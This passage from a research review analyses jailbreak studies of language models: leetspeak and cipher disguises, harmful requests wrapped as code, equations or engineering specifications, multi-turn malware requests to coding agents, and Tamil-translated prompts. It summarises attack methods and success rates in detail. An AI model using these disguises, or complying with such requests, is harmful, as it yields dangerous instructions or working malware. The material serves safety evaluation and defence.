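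Other results from 2024 fit this pattern. In their revised study, Handa and colleagues added a second cipher on top of word substitution. GPT-4o, the best of the four models at decoding, could still decode the best of these combinations 92% of the time, and its unsafe rate rose from 40% to 78%. On the other three models, every combination was less effective than word substitution alone. Even with the most effective combination, Gemini's unsafe rate fell from 66% to 32%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 88% to 46%.

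Together, these results suggest that each model has a band of difficulty in which it is exposed. An attack starts to succeed once the model can read the disguise, and stops succeeding once safety training covers it. If d is the difficulty of the disguise, the first two terms of the earlier formula for a successful attack become

P(harmful answer) = U(d) × (1 − R(d))

where U stands for understanding and R for refusal once the model has understood. Both fall as the disguise gets harder. Suppose a light disguise gives U = 0.99 and R = 0.97, a medium one 0.80 and 0.40, and a heavy one 0.05 and 0.10. The chances of a harmful answer are then about 3%, 48% and 4.5%. The exposed band exists because refusal fails at a lower level of difficulty than understanding does. Better reading widens the band by moving its upper edge, while broader safety training narrows it from below. If refusal reached as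 far as understanding, the band would disappear.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Babel*, describe much the same idea as an interval between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the model's safety components still detect the harmful request, and above the upper one, the model can no longer interpret it. They assume that this interval exists and show that the assumption predicts how success grows with repeated attempts. This result gives the assumption some support, but other assumptions could predict similar growth.

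### Does the band move with capability?

If better reading raises the difficulty at which disguises stop working, more capable models should be vulnerable to harder disguises. Huang and colleagues report this for the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families. The more capable model in each family also had the highest peak success rate. They concluded that bijection attacks get stronger with scale.

Their main results are less clear-cut. The table shows success on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. It also includes results from *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024), a related study by one of the same researchers, which applied several of 20 reversible transformations, including leetspeak, one after another in random order.

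| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented alphabet, one try (average) | 30.8% | 23.7% | 46.7% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| Invented alphabet, 20 to 40 tries | 82.1% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 64.1% | 59.1% |
| Any of 11 known encodings | 39.7% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| Stacked transformations, 25 tries | 87.5% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

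Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable to invented alphabets, as the scaling claim predicts. But GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Haiku. The results for stacked transformations show no upward trend either, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same score. People removed false positives from the invented-alphabet results, but only a language model judged the stacked-transformation results, so comparisons between those rows are unreliable. The claim about peaks comes from a smaller test with 35 requests and six tries each.

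Capability seems to determine which disguises a model can read. How often it then complies depends at least as much on its safety training, which differs between developers and versions. GPT-4o shows how much a version can matter: an attack that refines its prompts with another language model had reportedly succeeded 94% of the time on an early release, but managed only 34% on a later one with stronger safety tuning. (Both figures come from the AdvBench set of harmful requests.)

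CipherChat has clearer counterexamples to the idea that models that read encoded text better are less safe. Claude 2 gave relevant responses to 96% of the ASCII requests about crime, and none of those responses was unsafe. With Chinese requests written as Unicode numbers, GPT-4 gave more relevant responses than GPT-3.5 Turbo (98% compared with 72%) but fewer unsafe ones (10.7% compared with 26.6%).

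Gemini models were a different kind of exception in the bijection study. Attacks on them kept improving as the alphabet got easier, while attacks on the other model families got worse past some point. This result would still fit the band if Gemini's safety training covered so little that the band's lower edge was close to plain text, but the study doesn't test this.

Reading difficulty alone doesn't determine where the band lies. GPT-4o decoded Base64, ROT13, word substitution and reversed words almost equally well, yet their unsafe rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Handa and colleagues suggest that safety training can easily cover well-known encodings but misses newer ciphers. That is plausible and would explain why Base64 worked least well. But without access to the training data, anyone could explain any weak attack this way after the fact. A proper test would vary the safety training while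 keeping the model's reading ability fixed.

### A rival explanation

Huang and colleagues doubt that gaps in safety training are the main cause and propose computational overload instead. A model answering in an invented alphabet has to translate, compose an answer and check for harm at once, and if translation takes up most of its capacity, it checks for harm less reliably. Consistent with this, the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the alphabet got harder.

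Overload would also make success rise and then fall, so the bijection curves can't distinguish between the two explanations. A disguise that is unfamiliar but easy to decode would help, and word substitution comes close. GPT-4o decoded it 98% of the time, so the translation can't have been very demanding, but the model's unsafe rate was 40%, compared with 0% for the priming sentence alone. Gaps in safety training explain that better than overload does. For heavily scrambled alphabets, both could contribute.

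The string-composition study gives another reason to think the gaps are uneven. Many of Huang's 20 transformations were weak individually, but on every model, the share of requests broken by at least one of them was much higher than the share broken by the best one. Different transformations therefore worked on different requests. Some of this increase comes from having more chances. If every try had an independent 7% chance of success, 25 tries would break about 84% of requests, roughly the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

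### How weak leetspeak is alone

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery made the largest early measurement of leetspeak alone. They sent 352 harmful requests to four open models, using 25 kinds of jailbreak. The table compares leetspeak with another spelling disguise and a popular persona prompt that has the model play an amoral chatbot in a story.

| Jailbreak | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
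| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leetspeak | 19.32% | 7.10% | 6.82% | 10.51% |
| Vowels removed | 17.61% | 4.26% | 10.51% | 7.10% |
| Amoral persona | 96.59% | 92.61% | 97.73% | 68.47% |

Leetspeak worked so rarely that the researchers left it out of their main analysis, which looked at what successful jailbreaks do inside a model. Even these low rates may be too high, because two models judged each response and the researchers kept the higher score. They also didn't report a rate for plain requests, so some of the successful requests might have worked without a disguise. The published example also drops vowels and uses text-message abbreviations, so the disguise isn't purely leetspeak.

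Results from the two Vicuna models still suggest that reading ability matters. Of the 25 jailbreaks, 19 succeeded less often on the larger model than on the smaller one. Leetspeak and missing vowels were among the six exceptions, and both worked at least two and a half times as often on the larger model. This pattern would fit a larger model that was generally harder to jailbreak but better at reading odd spelling. The researchers didn't measure reading ability, so this explanation is a guess.

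The bijection study tested 11 known encodings, including leetspeak, on two of the stronger models of 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the encodings got either model to comply with any of 50 AdvBench requests.

The band explains this weakness fairly well, because leetspeak is easy to read and also easy to cover in training. *All You Need is "Love"* predicted in 2018 that training on leetspeak examples would work well, because its leetspeak followed a fixed table of substitutions that gave each word only one disguised form. A developer could apply the same kind of table to an existing collection of refusals, though real leetspeak varies more.

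### What personas and formats add

Prompts that people share online rarely use leetspeak alone. They may also include a persona, a line that pushes the model to comply, or an instruction to write the answer in leetspeak. The odd spelling is the most visible feature of such a prompt, but it may not be why the prompt works.

The priming-only row in the earlier table helps separate the effect of leetspeak from that of priming. On Llama 3.1 70B, priming alone produced unsafe responses to 48% of the requests, compared with 44% when leetspeak was added. On the 8B model, the rates were 66% and 72%, a difference of three requests. Leetspeak therefore added little or nothing on either model. With leetspeak added, however, the rate rose from 0% to 24% on GPT-4o and from 8% to 48% on Gemini. These two models could read leetspeak well and usually refused the primed requests in plain English, so there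 were refusals for leetspeak to bypass. But Handa and colleagues didn't test leetspeak without priming, so these increases may depend on combining the two.

The first version of their study tested the parts of the word-substitution attack separately. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of plain requests, 28% after the researchers replaced the unsafe words, and 34% when they also added priming. For ChatGPT, the rates were 2%, 28% and 50%. Each request got two attempts and sometimes a follow-up question, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single prompt. Priming had a much larger effect on ChatGPT than on GPT-4, where most of the increase came from substitution.

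SelfCipher, a CipherChat variant, doesn't encode anything. Its prompt describes the model as an expert in "Cipher Code" and includes unsafe examples in ordinary language. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 70.9% of the English requests about crime, slightly more than with ASCII encoding. When the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English", the rate dropped to 1.0%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model has a "secret cipher" of its own. A simpler explanation is that the cipher framing and examples together worked as a kind of role play.

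The unsafe examples mattered for the real ciphers too. When harmless examples replaced them, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% in the Caesar cipher. With unsafe examples in plain English, the rate was only 1.0%, so the large effect in ASCII required both the cipher and the unsafe examples.

Asking for the answer in leetspeak creates a different problem, because the judge must be able to read it too. *UniComp* (2026), a study of compressed models, describes a case where a model refused a harmful request, but wrote the refusal in garbled leetspeak, and the automatic judge marked it as harmful. The same judge sometimes marked harmful answers in other odd formats as safe. On this part of the test, it agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time.

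Low success rates can be just as ambiguous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives three possible reasons for its low rates on encoded prompts, which its results can't distinguish: the model may not have decoded the request, the judge may not have understood the answer, or the system may have detected the disguise.

Newer models resist fixed disguises much better than 2024 models did. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), about 50,000 attempts with fixed obfuscations on each model produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). At the Opus rate, 25 independent tries would break at most about 4% of requests, whereas Huang's stacked transformations broke more than 80% on every model. This comparison is rough because the requests, disguises and judges differed. On both newer models, a single try with persuasive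 wording and no disguise succeeded more often than obfuscation did (3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5).

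## Requests posed as programming tasks, 2023–2026

A programming task can disguise a request without misspelling or encoding any words. The method looked weak in Liu and colleagues' 2023 comparison, partly because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. From 2024, researchers wrote code prompts that made this mistake less likely. They reported success rates of 80% or more on GPT-4, which had refused most of Wei and colleagues' leetspeak requests.

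### Harmful code, and harmful answers wrapped in code

People use "code-generation attack" for two different things. Sometimes the attacker wants harmful software, such as spyware, and the code is the product. At other times the attacker wants an answer in prose, and the code is only a wrapper. The earlier `bake_bread` function was a wrapper, and it never has to run. Someone who asks a model to complete the next function, by contrast, wants code that works:

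```python
def dough_weight(flour, water, salt):
    """Return the weight of the dough in grams."""
```

Language models can tell requests for code from requests for security knowledge fairly reliably. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models sorted 6,675 prompts from eight test sets into requests for executable code and requests for security knowledge. All five agreed on 76.9% of the prompts. An earlier panel of different models had sorted 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels' majority labels matched on 94.45% of those.

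Models also seem to refuse code requests less often than matching prose requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review by the same researchers, cites their unpublished test of 13 models specialised for coding. These models refused nearly all the prose requests, but their refusal rates for matching code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. A refusal rate that combines the two is therefore hard to interpret. The review covers 13 test sets of malicious coding requests, which mix the two kinds in different proportions, and warns against comparing refusal rates across sets.

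### Questions inside a program

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns harmful requests into unfinished Python programs. Each program stores the request as data, and the model has to recover it and write the answer as entries in a list. The researchers sent all 520 AdvBench requests once to each of eight models. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) counts only 36 of those requests as asking for code, so the test almost entirely measures the effect of presenting non-code requests as code. GPT-4 judged the text the models put in the list and agreed with the majority of human raters 95% of the time.

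The program stored the request as a single string, as separate words, or as separate words in reverse order. The table shows how often each form succeeded.

| Model | Single string | Separate words | Reversed words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
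| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety training generalises less well as prompts look less like ordinary language. The averages support this, rising from 51% to 68% to 78%, but only the two GPT-4 versions and Claude 2 follow the pattern throughout. The Llama 2 models were most vulnerable in the middle column, and the harder forms were no more effective against the first three models.

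This is roughly what an exposed band would look like. GPT-3.5 barely resisted the plainest program, so a harder one could only confuse it. GPT-4 refused most of the easy programs and could still follow the difficult ones. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller models sometimes took the first word of a reversed request to be the whole task, so at least some of the drop in the last column occurred because the models misunderstood the request, but the study didn't measure understanding separately.

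No single form of CodeAttack got past the safeguards of all eight models more than 80% of the time. The study's headline claim that CodeAttack does so for every model holds only if you pick the most successful form for each model after seeing the results, and even then GPT-4 from June 2023 only just reaches 80%.

The rate also depended on the programming language. On a subset of 50 requests in the single-string form, Claude 2's rate rose from 24% in Python to 74% in Go, and the rate for GPT-4 from November 2023 rose from 12% to 40%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of Go in training data, which would make Go roughly comparable to a low-resource natural language. But they count C++ among the popular languages, and Claude 2's rate in C++ was already 72%. Rarity may explain the GPT-4 result, since that model's rate in C++ was only 16%, but the Claude 2 result must have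 another cause.

*CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the decoding explicit, with prompts that rearrange the words of a request and include a function to restore their order. The model predicts the function's output by reading the code, which is never executed. The average success rate was 77.5% across seven models and 820 requests, and 86.6% on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts also included wording that discouraged refusal, so they combined mismatched generalization with competing objectives.

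Lv and colleagues checked the requests that Llama 2 models had decoded and found that at most 14% matched the original word for word. GPT-4 judged that 86% to 97% kept the original meaning. As with leetspeak and other ciphers, an exact-match test would therefore badly underestimate how often the models recovered the meaning.

CodeChameleon worked less well on the two Vicuna models, succeeding 68.7% and 65.4% of the time, although several other attacks exceeded 90% on them. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker coding ability, which is plausible, but they did not test whether Vicuna could decode the prompts.

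### Adding an equation

*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) poses the request as an equation in words and asks for the solution as code. With one try per AdvBench request, the attack succeeded an average of 91.19% of the time across five GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and 97.62% across another five models (Claude 3.7, Grok 3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). It succeeded only 17.88% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, where none of the 15 other attacks compared exceeded 27.5%.

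Liang and colleagues tested each wrapper separately on 50 requests to find out what it contributed. Their baseline asked for the same breakdown into steps in ordinary language. The last row of the table, calculated here rather than reported in the study, gives the share of requests that an attacker would break by trying the equation and the code separately, if the two successes were independent.

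| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary language | 76% | 0% | 2% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Equation | 74% | 16% | 42% | 74% | 30% | 32% | 45% |
| Code | 96% | 26% | 66% | 98% | 54% | 54% | 66% |
| Both in one prompt | 100% | 74% | 94% | 98% | 88% | 70% | 87% |
| Separate tries (calculated) | 99% | 38% | 80% | 99% | 68% | 69% | 76% |

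Compared with trying the two parts separately, the combination helps on GPT-4, GPT-4o and especially GPT-4o mini, but makes almost no difference on the other three models. Liang and colleagues describe it as greater than the sum of its parts. That isn't literally true, since the parts' success rates, 45% and 66%, add up to more than the combination's 87%. Their gains over ordinary language also add up to slightly more than the combination's gain. Separate tries are a fairer comparison than the sum, because success rates can't exceed 100%.

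GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model on which requests written as an equation worked less well than requests in ordinary language. The model sometimes rearranged the terms of the equation and never produced any steps.

### Why weak readers are more exposed to code

GPT-3.5 Turbo had considerable accidental protection from ciphers, such as Base64 in Wei and colleagues' tests, because it failed to read them. Ren and colleagues put the request in a plain Python string instead. GPT-3.5 could follow ordinary Python, and it gave harmful answers 94% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap between their results is too large for those differences to explain.

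A simple code wrapper keeps understanding, U(d) in the earlier formula U(d) × (1 − R(d)), close to 1 on any model that programs competently, so the outcome depends almost entirely on refusal, R(d). Capable models also read leetspeak easily, but a leetspeak request still looks like an ordinary sentence, and these models mostly continued to refuse. A code wrapper keeps the normal spelling but turns the request into a programming task, and in 2024 models refused such requests much less reliably than those in leetspeak.

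A model that understands disguised requests well is not necessarily highly vulnerable to them. Llama 3.1 405B could hold whole conversations in a cipher, so it is very unlikely that it resisted EquaCode because it couldn't follow a short Python class.

If the attacker wants working software, a weak model may understand the request but be unable to write the program. This gives some of the same protection against misuse that a model's difficulty reading encoded prompts gives against ciphers.

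### Asking for the harmful program itself

Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, studied requests for malicious code. Their attack, CodeJailbreaker, gives the model an innocent instruction to update some software and puts the harmful purpose in a commit message, a programmer's note describing a change. They tested seven models on three tasks: writing a program from a description, completing a function, and filling in a missing block.

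The table compares the attack with direct requests. Each cell gives the share of responses that did not refuse, then the share containing code that matched the harmful purpose.

| Task | Requests | Direct | CodeJailbreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a program | 182 | 49.4% / 42.6% | 79.1% / 64.8% |
| Complete a function | 36 | 75.4% / 64.3% | 92.1% / 82.9% |
| Fill in a block | 64 | 96.2% / 74.8% | 98.2% / 79.2% |

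On the program-writing task, the attack scored 79.12%, compared with 49.37% for direct requests and 52.20% for direct requests with a popular jailbreak template added. These are gains of 29.75 and 26.92 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues report them as relative gains of 60.26% and 51.57%, which are easy to misread as percentage points.

The column for direct requests may be the more worrying one. Without any disguise, the models complied with about half of the requests for whole programs and nearly all of the requests to fill in a block. The three tasks used different requests, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model is less likely to refuse when the prompt already contains more of the program.

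Two of the seven models specialised in code, and both looked more resistant. When asked for whole programs, CodeLlama 13B failed to refuse 45.05% of the disguised requests and DeepSeek-Coder 7B 68.13%, while every general model exceeded 80%. The code models often began by agreeing and then returned an empty function, 97 times in total compared with 16 for the five general models. These responses still count as successful attacks in the 79.12% average because they aren't refusals.

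Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the code models had received special safety training. Limited ability would explain the pattern at least as well, because these two were small models and the other five included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CodeLlama wrote matching harmful code for 31.32% of the direct requests but only 19.23% of the disguised ones, so the disguise may have confused it. The resistance also largely disappeared when the models only had to fill in a block, and both complied with more than 90% of those requests, disguised or not. However, the study does not rule out that the models were refusing when they returned an empty function.

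The evidence on whether specialising in code makes a model less safe is mixed. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the single-string form succeeded 93% of the time against CodeLlama 70B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 70B further on code, and 40% of the time against Llama 2 70B itself. The form with separate words succeeded about equally often against both. The models may also have had different safety training, so coding skill isn't necessarily the reason for the gap.

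MOCHA, a test set by Zhou and colleagues, covers 13 kinds of malicious software. It includes conversations that split a harmful task into as many as five requests, most of which look ordinary on their own. Refusal rates were lower on these conversations than on single prompts, by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for Claude 3 Haiku.

A model can reasonably answer the opening questions in such a conversation, since many programmers ask the same things for good reasons. It fails when it keeps answering after the purpose has become clear. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the resulting code worked, so the 54-point fall in refusals doesn't mean that 54% more attempts produced usable malware.

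### Which explanations researchers have tested

Most of these studies attribute the jailbreaks to safety data that consists largely of conversation, but this explanation is still a guess for commercial models. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing it when they trained nine open models on about 10,000 malicious coding prompts. This changed the models' safety training but barely changed their coding ability, a separation that the cipher studies' experiments lacked.

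All nine models refused more after this training. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its average score on two ordinary coding tests fell from 80.1 to 79.3. It also improved from 38% to 71% on logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), which the researchers had left out of the training data. This suggests that missing examples are part of the problem, at least for requests for harmful code. But the new data included many single prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing more in general. Ordinary coding tests also don't measure whether the models began refusing legitimate security work.

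A related idea is that models' strong tendency to complete programs overrides refusal. Ren and colleagues tested this by putting a harmless sorting algorithm before their prompts to make them look even more like code. Success rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. With 50 requests, those increases amount to five and nine requests, so they could be partly due to chance. The result also fits the missing-data explanation, because the extra code makes a prompt look less like a conversation. Lv and colleagues found that instructions in code style succeeded more often than instructions in text style on all three Llama 2 models. This shows that format matters, but neither study establishes why.

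Liang and colleagues add that code draws a model's attention away from the harmful words. They illustrate this with a map of which words most affected the output for an example request. The map doesn't establish that the shift in attention caused the model to comply.

Another explanation is that code scatters the request across names, comments and data, so that no single part looks harmful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, ran the best test of this. They wrote 104 malicious coding tasks both in ordinary language and as engineering specifications, the documents that tell programmers what to build. In each form, they either kept or removed the words that gave the purpose away. These are the refusal rates:

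| Form of the request | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary language, risky words kept | 100% | 96% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary language, risky words removed | 66% | 50% | 41% | 38% | 55% |
| Specification, risky words kept | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Specification, risky words removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

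Removing the risky words helped the attacker, but the specification nearly eliminated refusals even with those words present, so hiding vocabulary is not the main reason these models complied. The specification also gave the model a professional role and demanded a certain kind of output, and Chen and colleagues say they tested all these features together. They also found that specifications shifted the models' internal activity towards the patterns associated with writing code. Pushing the activity along the directions that separated the conditions changed how often the models refused. This is causal evidence that something like a "coding mode" affects refusal, though only in five fairly small open models.

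Attacks could fail even when the model did not refuse. Mistral refused no specifications that left out the risky words, but 53 of its 104 responses were garbled. Chen and colleagues then built an automated attack that searches for effective specifications, and ran the resulting programs to check them. Across eight models, an average of 28.91% of attempts produced code that did what the request asked. Most code-attack studies never run the code, so their success rates probably overstate how much working malware an attacker would get.

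The remaining explanation is that output filters are designed for prose and miss harmful content in code. The evidence conflicts. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered CodeAttack's success rate by at most eight percentage points on any of five models. But when Liang and colleagues ran a filter on the complete answers, only 14% of their attacks got through. Neither team tested a filter on the same harmful content in both code and prose, so the effect of the format is still unknown.

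### Coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work over many steps, so a harmful request can reach it as part of a project. *Breaking the Code* (2025) introduced JAWS-Bench, which tests agents in workspaces that are empty, contain one file or contain several. Its judges check whether the agent complied, whether it produced what the attacker wanted, and whether the code was valid and ran. Across seven models, a model could be substantially more vulnerable when run as an agent than on its own. Agents complied more often when the workspace already contained code, much as models did in Ouyang and colleagues' block-filling task. Agents that refused at first often complied after planning or using tools.

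A test on newer models, run from April to June 2026, found a far wider gap. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave GitHub Copilot 204 harmful requests with each of four Claude and Gemini models. The agent complied with 8 of the 816 requests when asked directly, but with all 816 over the course of a long software project. Two experts confirmed all the unsafe answers.

Kumar and Maple also presented each request as a single code-fixing task, and again only 8 of 816 succeeded. That task was much simpler than CodeAttack or EquaCode, so the result doesn't prove that those attacks have stopped working. But on these four models, a basic code wrapper worked no better than asking outright. A safety test that sent one prompt at a time would have found almost no failures in any of them.

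## The Tamil test of 2024 and the language of the prompt

Most of the tests so far used one disguise at a time, nearly always in English. In June 2024, Rao and colleagues translated a typo prompt, a leetspeak prompt and a code prompt into Tamil, then tried them on three models that knew very different amounts of the language. *Jailbreak Paradox*, a short paper they called a work in progress, reports the results along with two theorems about detecting jailbreaks. The proofs have gaps and the experiment is tiny, but it raises the question of what happens when a model has to cope with an unfamiliar language as well as a disguise, which larger studies can help answer.

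### Three prompts in Tamil

Llama 2 7B Chat was the weakest of the three models in Tamil, and GPT-4o was the strongest. Tamil-Llama, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on Tamil text, came between them. To check this order, the researchers gave each model Tamil tasks in ten categories, such as reasoning, coding and ethics, and had GPT-4 mark the answers. They acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, but the gaps between the scores are very wide.

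The researchers chose one existing jailbreak from each family. Albert, the typo prompt, tells the model that it is a person living in a simulation. Pliny combines leetspeak with a fixed format for the answer. CodeJB takes two turns and uses the first to set up a special command for writing code. The researchers translated the prompts into Tamil with Bing Translate and put the typos back in by hand. They avoided longer jailbreaks because Tamil breaks into so many tokens that some popular persona prompts would have needed more than 4,000.

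| Model | Tamil score (out of 100) | Albert (typos) | Pliny (leetspeak) | CodeJB (code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 22.7 | Not understood | Not understood | Not understood |
| Tamil-Llama | 51.2 | Jailbroken | Not understood | Not understood |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | Resisted | Resisted | Jailbroken |

Five of the nine responses were comprehension failures, which would count as safe in an ordinary attack success rate. Llama 2 refused the Albert prompt, but only because it misinterpreted it as a request to create a fake AI profile. It responded to the Pliny prompt by explaining what leetspeak is. Tamil-Llama repeated part of the Pliny prompt and the last line of the CodeJB prompt. GPT-4o refused the Albert prompt. In response to the Pliny prompt, it followed the format and began writing in leetspeak but gave no harmful instructions.

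The pattern fits the idea of an exposed band that moves towards harder disguises as models get better at reading them, but it rests on two doubtful successes. The Albert request was about teaching children to use guns, and Tamil-Llama's published reply starts with protective equipment and stresses safe handling. The CodeJB request was for a script to break out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that isolates the programs inside it), but the published part of GPT-4o's script only makes up file names and looks for files to copy. A stricter judge could have rejected both, leaving no jailbreaks in the table.

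The requests differed too, so the columns don't isolate the effect of the disguise. GPT-4o may refuse questions about children and guns more firmly than questions about virtual machines. Each family had only one prompt, so a failure could be due to the family or to that particular example. The prompts also contain more than their disguises. Albert, for example, combines a persona with typos. The researchers tested neither the plain requests in Tamil nor the same jailbreaks in English, so the effects of the language, the disguise and the persona can't be separated.

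Translation also changed the disguises, because leetspeak works on Latin letters and Tamil has its own script. The researchers left some of Pliny's key phrases and symbols untranslated, and GPT-4o improvised. It wrote the Tamil word for "sorry" as "M@NN!KK@vum", spelling it in Latin letters and replacing some of them with symbols.

Safety training may also explain why Tamil-Llama and GPT-4o responded differently to Albert. Rao and colleagues describe Tamil-Llama as having seen Tamil but not being completely aligned in it. If so, Albert worked on Tamil-Llama because the model could read the prompt but had little training to refuse it, whereas GPT-4o could read it and refused.

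### Can a weaker model catch a stronger model's jailbreaks?

The researchers then asked each model to judge all nine responses. The table shows how many it judged correctly.

| Responses from | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Tamil-Llama | Judged by Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tamil-Llama | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

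GPT-4o judged seven of the nine responses correctly, but on its own responses it did no better than Tamil-Llama. Only two of the nine responses were jailbreaks, so always answering "not jailbroken" would also have scored seven, if misunderstandings count as harmless.

Rao and colleagues present these results as support for a theorem about stronger and weaker models. One model "Pareto-dominates" another if it is at least as good at every capability and better at one or more. According to the theorem, a dominant model can detect the jailbreaks of a model it dominates, but a dominated model can never detect all the jailbreaks of the dominant one. The Tamil scores don't establish dominance because they cover only Tamil, and Tamil-Llama could be worse than Llama 2 in English.

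The proof starts from a set of inputs that the stronger model handles better. Adding instructions to a harmless prompt from this set turns it into a jailbreak. If the jailbreak is also in the set, the proof's immediate conclusion is that the weaker model can't classify both prompts. If it isn't, the weaker model supposedly still can't classify the harmless prompt with confidence.

But a model that does worse at a task may still be able to do it. A model that matched GPT-4o at everything except Tamil poetry would count as dominated, yet it could still recognise every jailbreak that GPT-4o recognises. The other half of the theorem doesn't follow either, because dominance guarantees only that the stronger model detects jailbreaks at least as well as the weaker one, and both might detect them badly.

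A detector can sometimes flag an input without understanding it. Llama 2 could catch every Tamil jailbreak by blocking all Tamil, but it would block harmless Tamil prompts too. A useful detector must separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the strangeness of a text may not be enough to do that. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, measured how hard various prompts were for GPT-2, a small early model, to predict. Plain English prompts scored 23 if harmful and 26 if harmless. For a mixture of Hindi and English with misspelt words, the scores were 420 and 440. A filter could easily detect the odd spelling from these scores, but it would block harmful and harmless prompts alike.

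A weaker model could instead judge the output. Recognising a harmful answer is often easier than writing one, and the answer to a heavily disguised prompt may be in plain English. If it isn't, the detector can use a translator. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) translated ChatGPT's answers from 30 languages into English before GPT-4 judged them. GPT-4's verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters, but the raters read the same translations, so this doesn't test the translator. The theorem compares single models and doesn't cover a detector combined with a translator.

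The Tamil test did use outputs, and Llama 2 judged them very poorly. It even misjudged its own three responses, which were mostly in English, so the Tamil may not have been the only problem.

The paper's other theorem is that there will always be models for which no strong (arbitrarily accurate) jailbreak classifier exists. The proof assumes that some model is the most powerful one that attackers can still jailbreak, with power measured by accuracy and alignment. If a strong classifier existed for this model, a developer could attach it and return a safe reply whenever it detected a jailbreak. The combined model would be more powerful than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful.

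But a perfect classifier creates no contradiction. Nobody could jailbreak the combined model, so it wouldn't belong to the group in which the original model was supposed to be the most powerful member. The proof also assumes that this group has a most powerful member. If every prompt counts towards a model's power, a developer could improve any model with two successful jailbreaks by blocking one of them, so the most powerful member could have only one. A perfect classifier for that model would be trivial, because it would only have to flag a single prompt.

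Rao and colleagues suggest that the only logical way out of their paradoxes may be to limit how powerful models become, but their proofs don't support that. They had already found in 2023 that, in practice, attackers can also fool the judge. If an attack on a coding task tells the model to say nothing, the model might write a valid program that prints "nothing", and a test that only runs the code would pass it. GPT-4 as the judge would detect the problem, but a clever prompt could make it treat the attacker's instruction as the original task. The code test could sometimes catch that, so combining the two checks makes sense because they miss different attacks.

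### Why a language can work as a disguise

A translated request keeps its meaning, so it counts as a disguise. This is another case of mismatched generalization, because safety training has concentrated on English. Unlike people who use leetspeak, most people who write to a chatbot in Bengali aren't disguising anything, and they may get harmful answers without trying to.

Deng and colleagues measured this with 315 harmful requests, which native speakers translated into nine languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, medium-resource if it made up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. Each cell below gives the percentage of unsafe responses, then the percentage of invalid (irrelevant or incoherent) ones.

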